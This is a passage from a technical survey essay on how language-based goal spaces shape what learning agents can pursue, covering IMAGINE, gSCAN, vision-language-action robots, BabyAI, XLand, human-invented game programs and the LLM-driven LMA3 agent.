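Colas and colleagues also tried reducing the partner's feedback, with five runs per condition instead of ten. They compared these agents with ones that had no imagination but received full descriptions after every episode.

When the partner was present in a random 10% of episodes, agents with imagination matched that baseline on the withheld goals. When the partner was present for only the first 10% of training, they did significantly better than the baseline. Total feedback was about the same in both cases, so feedback was more useful early in training.

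This makes sense because the agent needs the descriptions to collect sentences and learn what the words mean. Once it has done both, it can practise using its own reward function, and further descriptions mainly refine that function. If a partner appears only now and then, the agent practises for longer with a poor reward function.

The researchers also tried a partner who gave only one positive and one negative description, either after every episode or after half of them. Agents with imagination again matched the baseline. The researchers did not test a partner who makes mistakes, although a reviewer asked about it. Mistakes could be more harmful than silence, since the agent would train its reward function on them and then use that function to reward itself.

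These results don't show that the agent could manage alone either, because the partner also arranges the scenes. Colas and colleagues describe the partner's reduced presence in terms of feedback, and don't say that the partner stopped arranging the scenes.

### What limited the agent

For most of the withheld goals, the main limit was how well the reward function and the policy generalized, rather than which sentences the agent could form. Agents with half of the imagined goals still improved, even on goals they had never formed, while agents with a flat policy had all of the sentences and gained nothing. The oracle's extra sentences about flowers brought no clear benefit. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* calls the learned reward function the technical cornerstone of IMAGINE, which seems right, though the flat policy's results show that a good reward function isn't sufficient.

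The imagined sentences still mattered, because without them success on the withheld goals stayed at about one half and agents had less reason to try watering a sofa. But the agent needed only enough suitable goals to practise on, not a sentence for every skill.

It is uncertain how far this applies outside Playground. The meta-review of Colas and colleagues' paper called the environment "quite simplistic" and said the paper would benefit from a richer grammar and goal space. One reviewer wanted to see the method tried in BabyAI, an existing environment for agents that follow instructions, and another suspected the design was too specific to Playground to extend easily.

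The researchers also did not compare IMAGINE with agents that draw their goals from a model of past states, such as the one Nair and colleagues built. They argue that a fair comparison would be difficult. Playground creates new objects for every episode, so a goal state that includes dogs and lions is unreachable in a scene with three red cats. Such a goal would also specify exact positions and sizes, whereas "grow any plant" only requires some plant to get bigger. These are good reasons, but without the comparison, the experiments show only that imagining goals is better than not imagining them, not that language is a better source of goals than images.

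The most serious limitation is the agent's input, which engineers had already divided into objects with separate features. These features match the vocabulary closely. The nouns depend on the object's type, the colour words on the colour values, "grasp" on a feature that records whether the agent is holding the object, and "grow" on the change in size. When the agent first combines "grow" with "tree", the two features it needs are already separate in its input.

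A robot with a camera would first have to learn to separate object features, such as size, from the rest of the image. A growing tree and a growing lion look different in pixels, and nothing in the image shows that the change in size is what matters. Colas and colleagues suggest adding a system that learns to pick out objects from images, but they did not test one. Even that might not help with a word like "tidy", which depends on the arrangement of many objects, not on a single feature of one object.

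## Compositional generalization in other agents and in current models

Researchers have also tested whether other agents can act on new combinations of familiar words, usually without the neatly separated input features that IMAGINE receives. Most of these agents follow someone else's instructions, but the results are also relevant to agents that set their own goals, because in both cases the policy has to act on a sentence. The results provide less evidence about whether agents can judge their own success, since a program or a person usually does that for them.

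### New pairs of familiar words

The simplest test withholds some verb-noun pairs from training. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent in a simulated 3D room, using first-person pixels as input. It learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others, it almost always did. In a harder version, the agent learned to lift every small object and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place over 90% of the time.

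This took no special network design, but the simulator made it easier. In the simulator, lifting hardly depends on an object's shape, so what the agent learns from lifting a pencil also works for a toothbrush. A real gripper might have to hold the two differently.

The agent's surroundings made a large difference even when the task stayed the same. When there were only ten objects and the agent had practised putting three of them on the bed, it succeeded with the other seven 63% of the time. In a flat grid version of the task, viewed from above, it succeeded 40% of the time. Centring the view on the agent raised this to 60%, probably because the agent then always appeared at the same place in the image. In another comparison, a network that had to pick out an object such as the red ball in a still picture was right 80% of the time for new pairs of colour and shape. A nearly identical network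 that controlled an agent, and so could approach the objects, was right every time.

Hill and colleagues also doubt that language was the main cause of the generalization. They built a task that agents could learn with or without an instruction naming the kind of object to collect. After enough training, agents with and without the instruction did about equally well on new pairs of colour and shape.

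In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) used a learned reward function, as IMAGINE later did. Their agent moved blocks around a grid to follow instructions such as "put a red circle north of a blue square". A grammar generated 990 instructions, and the researchers kept 10% of them out of training. The agent did as well on the held-out instructions as on the rest.

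The researchers trained the reward function on finished scenes paired with the right instruction, labelled as successes, and on states the agent had reached itself, labelled as failures. As the agent improves, more of the states labelled as failures are really successes, so the researchers used only the quarter of those states that the reward function rated least likely to be successes.

Withholding 10% of the instructions was a fairly mild test, since the other 891 must have included most words in many combinations. The researchers also built the networks from modules arranged to match each instruction's grammatical structure. Colas and colleagues (2022) describe this as one of two routes to systematic generalization. The other is a plain network in the right environment, as in the 3D room.

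### Easy and hard combinations

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues introduced gSCAN, a set of tests that separates easy combinations from hard ones, in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020). It grew out of Lake and Baroni's SCAN, in which a network translates commands into strings of actions but has no world to act in. gSCAN adds a grid with circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. Given a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously", the network has to output the whole sequence of actions without a single error.

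The networks train on more than 300,000 demonstrations, and each test includes something absent from the demonstrations. A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues ran most of the tests on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models (*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, 2021).

| What training leaves out | 2020 network | 2021 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing in particular | 98% | over 99% |
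| calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55% | over 99% |
| red squares as targets | 24% | over 99% |
| calling a circle of the second-smallest size "small" | 35% | over 99% |
| pushing squares of one heavy size | 93% | over 99% |
| targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "cautiously", except for one example | 0% | 0% |
| pulling "while spinning" | 23% | 22% |
| sequences of more than 15 actions | 2% | not tested |

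The transformer passed every test that paired a familiar object with a familiar property. Even the 2020 network did well at pushing heavy squares, which need two pushes to move one cell. It had pulled these squares and pushed other heavy shapes, and what it had learned from both was correct for this task. IMAGINE's agent did less well with trees, because what it had learned from feeding animals was partly wrong for plants.

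Ruis and colleagues also used Jacob Andreas's method to generate more training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar surroundings. The method could produce examples about red squares from examples about red circles and yellow squares. Success with red squares rose from 24% to 79%, but success on the ordinary test fell from 98% to 88%. Ruis and colleagues explain that phrases in similar surroundings aren't always interchangeable, and that no verbs or adverbs in gSCAN are. IMAGINE also treats words as interchangeable when they aren't, as when it proposes growing a lamp.

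The transformer also needed a lot of data for such a small language. Its scores on most tests dropped markedly when Qiu and colleagues trained it on less than about 40% of the examples.

### New words, new manners and longer sequences

In gSCAN, doing something "cautiously" means looking both ways before each step. The 2020 network failed completely after one example of the word and still scored below 5% after 50.

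Despite the zero scores, the transformer ended up at the correct position in 98% of the "cautiously" cases and 88% of the cases that combined "pull" with "while spinning". It usually followed the part of the command about the object but got the manner wrong. A reward function that checked only the agent's final position would have counted most of these attempts as successes.

The test with targets to the south-west involves no new language, because the commands don't mention directions. Both networks had been trained to go west and to go south, but not to do one after the other. They often reached the right row or column but never the target. Ruis and colleagues found that their network's attention was on the correct cell, so the trouble was probably in producing the route.

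Longer action sequences caused a similar problem. The network had trained on every possible command, but only in scenes that called for at most 15 actions. It got 95% of new examples in that range right, but only 19% of those that needed 16 actions and under 2% of those that needed 17.

*Grid-Bench* (2026) tests how well six large language models predict the final state of a grid from its starting state, explicit rules and a list of events. Accuracy falls sharply as the list grows, even among models that perform similarly on single events. The task tests prediction, not the pursuit of goals, but an agent that plans by predicting results would have the same difficulty with a long chain of steps.

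"Not" is a better-behaved case. Hill and colleagues trained their agent to follow instructions like "find something that is not a box" and then used "not" with objects it had never heard negated. The result depended on how many objects it had practised with:

| Objects practised with "not" | Success with new objects |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

The room contained two objects, so 40% is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to interpret "not a box" as "one of the other objects from training". In this case, a larger vocabulary gave the agent more sentences and also made it better at interpreting them.

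### The same instruction under different physics

Bahdanau and colleagues changed the environment rather than the instructions, making every red square immovable after training. The agent could still carry out nearly all the instructions by moving something else, but its success on those that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the reward function and trained the policy further in the changed environment, which raised success to 69%.

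The reward function remained useful because a circle is north of a square whichever of the two has moved. The policy had learned particular ways of producing that arrangement, and some no longer worked. This fits the researchers' expectation that knowing what an instruction requires carries over to new situations better than knowing how to achieve it, although practice recovered less than half of the lost performance.

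A second task shows the same gap on a larger scale. Its 36 instructions name arrangements of blocks, sometimes with a colour. About 390 million final states satisfy them, or roughly 11 million per instruction. The researchers wrote no reward function, trained on 100,000 examples and judged the results by eye. The agent built the right shape in 92% of episodes with four blocks, but in only 24% when four blocks of another colour were also present. It usually started on the right arrangement, but the extra blocks got in its way.

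### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Current robots often run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it on demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Pretraining gives VLAs a far larger vocabulary than any of the agents above, so one might expect new combinations to be easy for them.

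They aren't. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, took tasks that VLAs had trained on in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and changed one thing at a time. They ran 200 trials for each kind of change. The best of seven models was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence:

| What changed | π0.5 | The other six models |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94% | 82–98% |
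| where the object should go | 41% | 0–39% |
| which object to move | 25% | 0–10% |
| an object absent from training | 50% | 13–35% |
| the scene | 41% | 0–7% |

Six of the seven models did better with an object they had never trained on than with any new combination of familiar elements, whereas in gSCAN the transformer handled new pairs easily but had difficulty with a new word.

This is probably because the models made little use of the instruction. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, call this a vision shortcut. Suppose the demonstrations show a yellow cube going onto a yellow plate and a green cube going onto a green plate. The picture may be enough to predict the movement, so training doesn't force the network to use the words. If the robot is then asked to put the yellow cube on the green plate, it may instead carry out a combination it has seen in a similar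 scene. A new object may cause less trouble if the familiar movement still roughly works for it, whereas a request for a different familiar object requires a different movement.

gSCAN's scenes vary much more, so a network can't guess the target without reading the command. This may explain why its transformer found the right object and acted in the wrong manner, while the VLAs tend to act competently on the wrong object. Zhang and colleagues express the difference as a product:

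P(success) = P(reaching the right object or place) × P(success once there)

If a model completes 90% of the grasps it begins at the right object but reaches that object only 10% of the time, it succeeds in 9% of trials. To test whether the models could still complete tasks once they reached the right object, the researchers added a program that moves the arm to a suitable position near the object and then lets the unchanged model take over. This raised success by up to 57 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot. Some of the gain may come from other effects of the program, which also restricts the model's later movements and sometimes completes a placement itself. Still, it probably wouldn't have worked so well if the models had lost the skills.

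Yang and colleagues address the shortcut during training. They keep the picture from a demonstration and change the instruction to a combination that nobody has demonstrated. No recording shows the correct movements for this picture and instruction together, so they find another demonstration of the skill the instruction requires, such as placing something on the green plate. Training then adjusts the network's internal representation of the new instruction until it produces the right movements in the other demonstration's scene. The new instruction is rather like one of IMAGINE's imagined goals, since nobody has shown how to achieve it and the training signal comes from its familiar parts. The method improved success on new combinations for three VLAs in simulation and for one of them on a real robot.

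Longer instructions remain a separate difficulty. In a test reported in *APT* (2026), another paper on training VLAs, π0.5 succeeds more than 80% of the time at each of two tasks. It can also do them in turn when the instructions come one by one, but it fails when a single prompt contains both. The paper's own method handles the combined prompt, so the failure isn't common to all VLAs.

*π0.7* (2026) reports that a newer model recombines skills to solve new tasks. The paper concedes that the model may mostly be "remixing" behaviour from other situations, and argues that this is what compositional generalization amounts to. That seems right for a goal language, because if a robot achieves a goal that nobody listed, it makes little practical difference whether each movement resembles an old one.

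### How many combinations training has to cover

The number of goal sentences grows by multiplication, so nobody can demonstrate them all. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many tasks a policy must be trained on to generalize to the rest. A simulated arm had to pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They trained policies on some of these tasks and tested them on the others. The total number of demonstrations was fixed, and every object, container and button appeared somewhere in training. Success on new combinations was 1% after training on four tasks, 24% after eight and 82% after 16.

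The coverage of pairs in training explains much of the improvement. At a given training size, the policy did better on a new task when training had included more of that task's pairs, such as a particular object with a particular container. There are 48 pairs: 16 of object and container, 16 of object and button, and 16 of container and button. Each task contains three pairs, so covering all 48 takes at least 16 tasks.

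Sixteen tasks are also enough to cover every pair. One way to choose them is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, then assign each combination of object and container the button whose number is the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by 4. A policy trained on 16 tasks that covered every pair once succeeded on 78% of attempts at new combinations. Policies trained on all 64 tasks scored 79%.

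The reduction in demonstrations grows with the length of the instruction. Five choices of four options each give 1,024 possible tasks, but 16 well-chosen ones still cover every pair of options from different choices. The goals a robot can carry out may multiply much faster than the demonstrations it needs, although Wang and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also require covering some combinations of three or more elements.

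Coverage of the right pairs matters most when one part of an instruction changes the meaning of another. In a second task, the arm had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so where the first object could go depended on a word about a later step. Policies did better on new instructions when training had covered more pairs of first object and second container. A policy that received only the current step of the instruction did well on the 64 independent tasks but couldn't reliably solve this one, because its input during the first step didn't include the name of the second container.

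These policies learned from scratch on top of a fixed image network, so the numbers may not apply to pretrained VLAs, but the reason for failure looks similar. A policy trained on only four of the 64 tasks had a success rate of 0.4% on the others. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64, the rate rose to 55%. This suggests that the policy already had most of the skills but lacked a reliable way of choosing between them. It isn't evidence of generalization in the strict sense, because the tested combinations were no longer completely new.

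### When the agent improves and the language stays the same

Limits that come from an agent's incompetence can disappear quickly. In gSCAN, success with red squares rose from 24% to over 99% in a year with a different network but the same vocabulary, grammar and training examples. For the robot arm, 64 demonstrations were enough to make a large difference, and for the VLAs, a program that corrected the arm's position was enough.

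None of this required a new word or rule. If a designer leaves an unwanted goal in the language because the agent always fails at it, the next version of the agent may well achieve it. Only failures caused by the world, such as the failure to grow a lamp in Playground, are sure to remain as the agent improves.

A better network can't loosen the limits set by the grammar. gSCAN's commands could not refer to "a blue square north of a red circle" until Qiu and colleagues added words for spatial relations and generated about 32,000 instructions with them. The transformer scored 95% on ordinary examples of the new commands. It scored 59% on targets to the north of another object when training had left these out, and 50% in the same test with targets to the south-west. Older and simpler networks scored between 75% and 82% on these two tests, so here too, the goals an agent could reach depended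 on its network.

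## Larger hand-built goal languages: logical formulas and programs

Playground's grammar allows about 256 goals because its designers wanted a small set. Other designers have written goal languages that allow more than 10¹⁸ goals, or infinitely many, by adding ways to combine conditions. They still choose basic conditions, such as whether one object is near another, by hand, so every goal is a combination of them.

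### BabyAI's instructions

BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows instructions written in Baby Language, a small subset of English that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues created in *BabyAI* (2018). *Think Before You Act* (2023) lists the four basic instructions: open a door, go to an object, pick up an object, and put one object next to another. The words "and", "then" and "after" join basic instructions into longer ones, and "then" and "after" also set their order. According to *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent that does the two parts in the wrong order fails the whole instruction and gets no reward.

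Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions. To keep the instructions readable, they allow only one "then" or "after" in each, and "and" only within the parts on either side of it. An instruction therefore contains at most four basic instructions, two on each side. With C basic instructions, there are roughly C² ways to fill each side and two choices of joining word, so there are about 2C⁴ instructions in all. The published figure implies that C is about 59,000. Nearly all of these basic instructions must be "put" instructions, because only "put" mentions two objects, and about 240 ways to describe an object would be enough to produce them.

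Many of the instructions mean the same thing. "A then B" is equivalent to "B after A", and "A and B" to "B and A". Counting equivalent instructions as one goal divides the total by about eight, leaving roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ different goals. Yet the language can't express "open the red door, then the blue door, then the green door", because that requires using "then" twice.

A hand-written program called a verifier checks whether the agent's actions have achieved the goal, however the agent did so. To carry out "pick up the blue ball", the agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and push something out of the way, although none of these steps are in the instruction.

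### XLand's formulas

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, expressed goals as logical formulas instead of sentences. Their environment, XLand, is a simulated 3D space for up to three players, who see it in the first person and can carry objects. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

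The basic conditions are predicates, statements that are true or false of the current state. Each is about whether one thing is near another, whether something is on a certain floor, or whether a player sees or holds something. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a set of predicates or negated predicates that must all be true at once. A state satisfies the goal if it satisfies at least one option. Any formula made with "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten in this form, called disjunctive normal form, if the rewritten formula can be any length.

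Suppose somebody wants a smuggling game, in which a player has to carry a black cube out of the opponent's sight or leave it unguarded on the blue floor. Four predicates are enough:

(hold(me, black cube) and not see(opponent, me)) or (on(black cube, blue floor) and not near(opponent, black cube))

To compute the reward, the simulator gives each condition the value 1 or 0, takes the lowest value within each option, and then takes the highest value among the options:

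| State | Carry unseen | Leave unguarded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| player carries the cube, opponent watches from a distance | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1) = 0 | 0 |
| player carries the cube, opponent is far away and can't see | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0, 1) = 0 | 1 |
| cube is on the blue floor, opponent stands beside it and sees the player | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| cube is on the blue floor, opponent is far away and can't see | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1) = 1 | 1 |

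No predicate mentions smuggling, and Stooke and colleagues don't describe this game, but their simulator could reward it without any new code.

The formula doesn't quite capture smuggling, though. If the cube starts on the blue floor and the opponent is elsewhere, the player gets a reward without touching the cube. XLand's rewards depend only on the current state, so a goal can't require the player to have carried the cube there first. Unlike XLand, BabyAI can require conditions to be met in a particular order, although the conditions themselves are much simpler.

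Giving the players different goals produces familiar games. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, a player gets a reward for holding a sphere of one colour, unless the opponent holds a sphere of the same colour or the colour that beats it.

Stooke and colleagues report more than 10¹⁸ goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games, using about 200 predicates (counting negated ones separately) and goals made of three options with three predicates each. The second figure looks slightly high, since the upper bound in their theorem is about 5 × 10³⁶ for exactly 200 predicates, although a few more predicates would raise it to 10³⁷. They also point out that counting formulas would exaggerate the number of goals. There are 200⁹, or about 5 × 10²⁰, ways to write nine predicates in a row, but many are equivalent.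 For example, "see a purple sphere or don't see one" and "hold a yellow cube or don't hold one" are both true in every state.

The same formula can also require very different behaviour depending on the situation. If the goal is to hold a purple or a yellow sphere and both are in plain view, the player should go to the nearer one. If the spheres are on a higher floor, the player may have to move another object to reach one. If the opponent uses its gadget on sight, the player may do best to stay hidden at first.

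Stooke and colleagues trained an agent on 700,000 games that did not include capture the flag, and it could then play a version of that game. It also earned some reward in every test level that humans could solve. This is a low standard, but the agent often met it with goals it had never trained on.

### Whether 10¹⁸ goals can be predefined

In their survey, Colas and colleagues call XLand's goal space large and combinatorial, but they group it with work in which goals come only from a "pre-defined bounded space". The designers did fix the predicates and the ways to combine them, but they can't have considered the goals one by one. At one goal per second, reading 10¹⁸ of them would take about 32 billion years. Even if every player in the 700,000 training games had a different goal, training would have covered only about two goals in a trillion.

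Nearly all of XLand's goals are therefore unlisted, but all of them are foreseeable, because a program can immediately check whether a given formula belongs to the language. A designer can also exclude a whole family of goals by deleting a predicate. Without "see(opponent, me)", for instance, no goal could directly reward a player for staying out of sight, though players would still have a reason to hide from opponents who use a gadget on any player they see.

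The survey contrasts predefined spaces with IMAGINE, whose goals it describes as extending to any combination of the goals the agent has met. The main difference from XLand is that IMAGINE's agent picks its own goals and learns to judge success, whereas in XLand the training system picks the games and the simulator evaluates the predicates. The survey's contrast is weak as a claim about size or predictability, since IMAGINE's 136 new sentences are far fewer than XLand's goals and just as easy to predict.

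### Games that people invented

The size of a language doesn't show whether it can express the goals people care about. Colas and colleagues think the goals in current research cover only a small fraction of the types of goals humans pursue. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected goals from people and then built a language to fit them.

The researchers recruited participants online and placed each one in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and other objects. After exploring the room, participants had to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, using only what was in the room. They described the game in their own words, tried it out and could revise it. Those who succeeded took 44 minutes on average.

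The researchers kept 98 games. Many involved throwing balls into the bin or stacking blocks, but some were stranger. One participant wanted the player to throw a pillow to the middle of the room and to have a pink, a blue and a brown object there too. In another game, the player had to copy a block tower, using the same types of block in the same arrangement.

Davidson and colleagues translated every game by hand into a programming language based on PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems. Each program has a section of "preferences", which describe what the player should do, and a section of scoring rules. It can also say how to prepare the room and when the game ends. The core of the preference for throwing a ball ?b into a bin ?h looks like this:

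```
(then
  (once (agent_holds ?b))
  (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))
  (once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b))))
```

"Once" requires a condition to be true in one state, and "hold" requires it to stay true until the next step. The player must first hold the ball and then let go of it, and the ball must keep moving until it comes to rest in the bin. The program expresses throwing without a word for it. It covers slightly more than the English word "throw", because a ball that rolls out of the player's hand also meets the middle condition.

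Unlike XLand's language, this one can put conditions in order, and its scoring rules can count how often the player has satisfied a preference, both of which matter for these games. XLand's formulas could give a reward when a ball was near something, but they couldn't give a point for each successful throw. The new language also lets conditions contain other conditions without limit, so there are infinitely many possible programs.

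### How much the language captured

Davidson and colleagues discarded 22 games, leaving 98. Eight broke the rules, six were duplicates, six were too unclear, and two were too complex to model. One of the complex games referred to the simulator's own controls, and the other described several games or levels at once. Leaving out the duplicates and rule-breakers, the language covered 98 of 106 games, or 92%. Leaving out the six unclear games as well raises the figure to 98%.

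Both figures are biased in the language's favor, because the researchers revised it while translating these same games. They started with plain PDDL and added to it whenever a participant wanted something it couldn't express. A fairer test would be to stop changing the language and then translate games from new people, which they did not do. They held out 20 games in one experiment, but only when training the program that scores games, and by then they had already fitted the language to all 98.

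How often the games reuse the same structures gives some idea of how such a test might go. Ignoring which objects are involved, the programs contain 126 different structures, such as "the player once holds an object". The five most common make up 47.5% of all occurrences, but 63 appear only once, and these account for about 12% of occurrences. A standard statistical estimate treats that share as the chance that the next structure will be new. If it holds here, roughly one in eight structures in a fresh set of games would be absent from the original 98. The grammar would already allow many of these, so the estimate doesn't give the rate at which designers would need new predicates, which remains unknown.

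A translation can also look correct but miss what the person meant. Davidson and colleagues checked for this with recordings of the participants in the room, using an interpreter that runs a program on a recording and works out the score. It showed that 86 of the 98 participants did at least one thing their own translated game required, but only 56 satisfied every part. The other 42 may have failed at their own game or not really tried, since they earned nothing extra for playing it, but some of the translations may also be wrong.

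The programs have 249 parts, and the interpreter found 226 of them satisfied in at least one recording. Of the remaining 23, the researchers judged 11 to be achievable but very hard. The other 12 used rare conditions that the language can state but the interpreter can't yet evaluate.

The task excluded many of the goals that would be hardest to write as programs. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. Subjective goals are also difficult, because two listeners may understand the same words differently, while a program has only one meaning. They suggest representing such goals with a probability distribution over several programs. They think games for several players, such as tag, would fit the general approach but would require changes to the language.

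An odd goal need not be hard to express. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every spot of a supermarket car park. Their bedroom language has no term for a parking spot, but repeating an action once for each item in a set is easy to program. Many eccentric human goals may likewise have a familiar structure but involve a noun the language lacks. Designers could cover these goals by adding words, provided they know which words to add.

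### Generating new games

To invent its own goals, a system needs a way to find good programs among the infinitely many that the grammar allows. To show that the grammar alone isn't enough, Davidson and colleagues compared their generator with a baseline that draws programs at random, using the grammar's rules about as often as the human games do. They drew 6,144,000 random programs, as many as their generator considers in a full search, and checked each for basic coherence, such as whether it uses every preference it defines. All 98 human games passed this check, but only 11 of the random programs did.

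Although the language was built around human games, most of the goals it generates without further guidance are nonsense, such as putting a bin inside a ball. IMAGINE's word-swapping has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it produces goals about growing lamps.

The Goal Program Generator adds two things to the grammar. The first is a fitness function, which scores how human-like a program is. The researchers trained it to score each human game higher than 1,024 damaged copies, each made by replacing a random piece of the game with a random but grammatical one. The function's 89 features include how common a game's structures are among the human games and what proportion of its conditions appear in the recordings of people playing.

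The second is an evolutionary search called MAP-Elites. It sorts programs into 2,000 cells by features such as how many preferences they have and whether these involve throwing or stacking. It starts with random programs and repeatedly alters one, often by exchanging a piece with another program. The new version stays if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. Keeping the best program in each cell stops the search from filling up with near-copies of one good game.

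After about six million attempts, every cell contained a program that passed the coherence check. In 76% of these programs, at least one recording satisfied each part. Without the two features based on the recordings, the figure fell to 29%. People's behaviour therefore gave the generator information, missing from the grammar, about what is possible in the room.

The 98 human games occupy only 47 of the 2,000 cells. In most of the other 1,953, the generator produced kinds of game that no participant had proposed.

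### How people rated the games

Davidson and colleagues then asked 100 new participants to rate games without knowing where they came from. Some were human games, some were generated games from the same cells ("matched"), and some were generated games from cells with no human game ("unmatched"). There were 30 of each. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, include these:

| | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
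|---|---|---|---|
| understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The human and matched games did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions. The matched games weren't simply copies of the human ones, since on average only about a third of the recordings that satisfied part of a human game or its matched counterpart satisfied part of both. Unmatched games scored clearly lower on how understandable, fun and human-like they were. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers excluded the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness from the analysis.

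The ratings are weaker evidence that the programs capture human goals. Raters read descriptions that GPT-4, a large language model, had written from the programs, rather than the participants' own descriptions. In this form, even the human games scored below "moderately human-like", the middle of the scale. Translation may have removed some of what made the games seem human, but nobody rated the original descriptions for comparison. Raters also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so the study could easily have missed a small difference between human and matched games.

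Games that the fitness function scored higher seemed more human-like and more fun to play, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues think the function favours the games most typical of their collection, and its highest scores do go to simple ball-throwing games. A generator trained to imitate human goals may therefore avoid much of the nonsense its language allows, but also miss the unusual goals that the language makes possible.

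Some generated games are also incoherent in ways a person would notice at once. One gives points for throwing balls but takes points away when they land in the bin. Every condition makes sense, and a player could follow the rules, but few people would think of it as a game. The researchers suggest that large language models could help with this incoherence and could also take over translating people's descriptions into programs.

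## Agents whose goals come from a language model

IMAGINE's agent can't form a goal with the word "flower", because its partner never uses that word. A large language model already has words for almost everything people write about, so an agent that gets its goals from one doesn't have this gap. Other things still limit its goals, including the prompt, the part of the system that judges success, the available actions, the simulated world and the rule for choosing which goals to practise.

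### LMA3 and the text kitchen

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) built LMA3, an early agent of this kind. It acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen, by issuing commands such as "take knife". The kitchen contains seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. Of the 143 possible commands, 30 to 50 are available at any moment. An episode lasts 25 commands and always starts from the same arrangement.

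A 2023 version of ChatGPT does three jobs for the agent:

1. *Proposing goals.* Before an episode, the model reads a record of the previous one and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already achieved. It proposes a larger goal and breaks it into two to four steps from the list. One such goal was to assemble a meal of fried potato and roasted apple on a dining chair.
2. *Relabelling.* After the episode, the model reads the record of what happened and describes up to ten goals the agent achieved, whatever it was attempting. It also gives the step at which the agent achieved each one.
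3. *Judging.* The model reads the record again and decides whether the agent achieved the proposed goal, its steps and the relabelled goals. Checking the relabelled goals guards against descriptions of things that never happened.

The relabeller replaces IMAGINE's social partner. The judge reads the whole episode rather than a single state, so the agent can pursue goals like "use the oven for the second time".

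The policy is simple. For each goal description, the agent stores the shortest sequence of commands that has achieved it. To pursue a larger goal, it runs the stored sequence for each step in turn and then tries random commands, favouring rare ones. This works only because the kitchen never changes. The researchers wanted to study goals rather than skills, and a better policy would have needed far more episodes. Even with this simple policy, the experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, which cost about $4,400.

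### Nine thousand descriptions

LMA3 collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. There are probably fewer skills than descriptions, because "pick up the knife" and "wield the knife", for example, seem to describe the same command. The researchers also counted the different verbs that began the descriptions, as a rough measure of the kinds of action involved, but they note that this treats "grab" and "pick up" as different kinds.

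Other descriptions do set new conditions for success. "Cook two red ingredients" can be met with any suitable pair, and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" uses a verb that CookingWorld doesn't have.

To find out where the variety came from, the researchers removed parts of the system:

- The relabeller's prompt contains 11 example descriptions, written by people. Replacing elaborate examples, such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient", with plain ones, such as "roast a white onion", greatly reduced the variety of goals. The agent also combined actions less often in a single goal.
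- Without the goal proposer, variety fell slightly.
- When the model no longer wrote out its reasoning before answering, variety fell dramatically.

The prompt therefore limits LMA3's goals a good deal, even though it forbids nothing. The paper's claim that LMA3 needs no human or engineer input seems too strong when 11 phrases make so much difference.

### The test on 69 goals

The researchers also wrote 69 goals by hand, mostly by combining each type of action with the objects it suits, as in "slice the green apple". They didn't give LMA3 this list, but most versions of the agent still learned to achieve a large fraction of the goals on it.

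The agents had done more than this score suggests. When the researchers searched the stored command sequences with a program that recognises all 69 goals, success rose to between 96% and 99% without further practice. An agent trained on the list scored 100%. LMA3 had often achieved a goal on the list while the relabeller described something else in the same episode, even though the language model had all the words needed to describe that goal.

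This test covers only simple actions, as the researchers acknowledge, and the versions of LMA3 score almost the same on it. The version without elaborate examples scored 99%, one point above the full system, even though its goals were much less varied.

The judge is another weak point. On 100 episodes that people had labelled, it missed 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures. Some errors could last, because the agent keeps the shortest sequence for each goal, so a false success can replace a longer sequence that works. One of the worked examples in the relabeller's prompt contains such an error. The player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85. The sample answer gives step 84 for the slicing, so an agent that stored the commands up to that step would never slice the potato.

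### Why the proposed goals were nearly all meals

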